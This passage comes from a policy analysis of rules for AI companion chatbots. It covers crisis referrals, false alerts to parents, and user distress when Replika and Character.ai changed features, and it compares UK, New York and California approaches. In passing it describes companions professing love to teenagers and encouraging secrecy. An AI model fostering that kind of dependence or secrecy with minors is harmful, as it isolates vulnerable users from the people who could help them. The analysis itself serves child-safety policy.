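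Crisis referrals have a clearer purpose, but they help only if the person acts on them. Adam Raine died even though, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help, which suggests that referrals should not be relied on alone. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how often they issued referrals, but these reports will not show whether anyone called.

Alerts to parents also depend on accurate detection. OpenAI has reported signs of suicidal thinking or intent at a rate of about 0.15%. Fraser and colleagues calculate that this means more than a million such conversations a week on ChatGPT. If 0.15% of a companion's one million weekly users were at risk, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. Only about 12% of its alerts would be right.

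These accuracy figures are invented, but they show why the response matters. An unnecessary hotline number is a small nuisance, but needlessly messaging a teenager's parents might stop her from confiding in anyone, and could be dangerous if she was writing about violence at home.

### Distress from reminders and sudden changes

A reminder might also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Someone who turns to a companion at 1 a.m. because nobody else is awake may not feel better after reading that it isn't a person. This harm is plausible but has not been measured. A company could reduce the risk by putting the reminder in plain text outside the conversation and suggesting a person to contact.

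There is better evidence that sudden restrictions distress attached users. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play. Many users described grief at the change in their companions, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. The reaction shows that the way a company withdraws such a feature matters, though not that Replika should have offered it to everyone.

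Character.ai ended open-ended chats for under-18s more gradually in November 2025. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks. This gave teenagers time to say goodbye, though nobody appears to have tested whether it reduced their distress.

New York's second law has no phase-in period for children who already have companions. On 1 January, a character that has spent a year professing love for a teenager will have to stop, and it will no longer be able to use what the teenager told it the week before. Companies could make the change gradually during December and explain it in advance. If UK ministers restrict features that children already use, they could require companies to do the same.

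### Lists of banned features and a duty of care

Fraser and colleagues sort rules on companions into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep people, especially children, away from harmful material. Relational measures address unhealthy aspects of the user's relationship with the companion. Accountability measures make companies assess risks and answer for them. They found that Australia's online safety code was strong on blocking and accountability but could do more about relationships. Their comparison predates New York's second law, which adds many relational rules, and California's SB 1119, which adds audits.

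The UK's planned ban on sexual chatbots for under-18s restricts access, while its compulsory breaks regulate the user's relationship with the companion. Ministers could go further without banning companions altogether by adopting parts of New York's list. For example, they could include its ban on encouraging secrecy but leave out the rules that might apply to a tutor or prevent a safety check.

Any list will miss harmful behaviour that its drafters did not foresee. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend an open-ended duty of care, which would require a company to respond to harm even if no specific rule mentioned it. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that companions posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, but the California Legislature's summary of the final law omits this duty.

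A duty of care could cover a case like the 12-year-old's. But the company would have to judge when her reliance had become harmful, and the regulator would have to prove that the company had judged badly. Both would largely be guessing, because there have been no trials in children.
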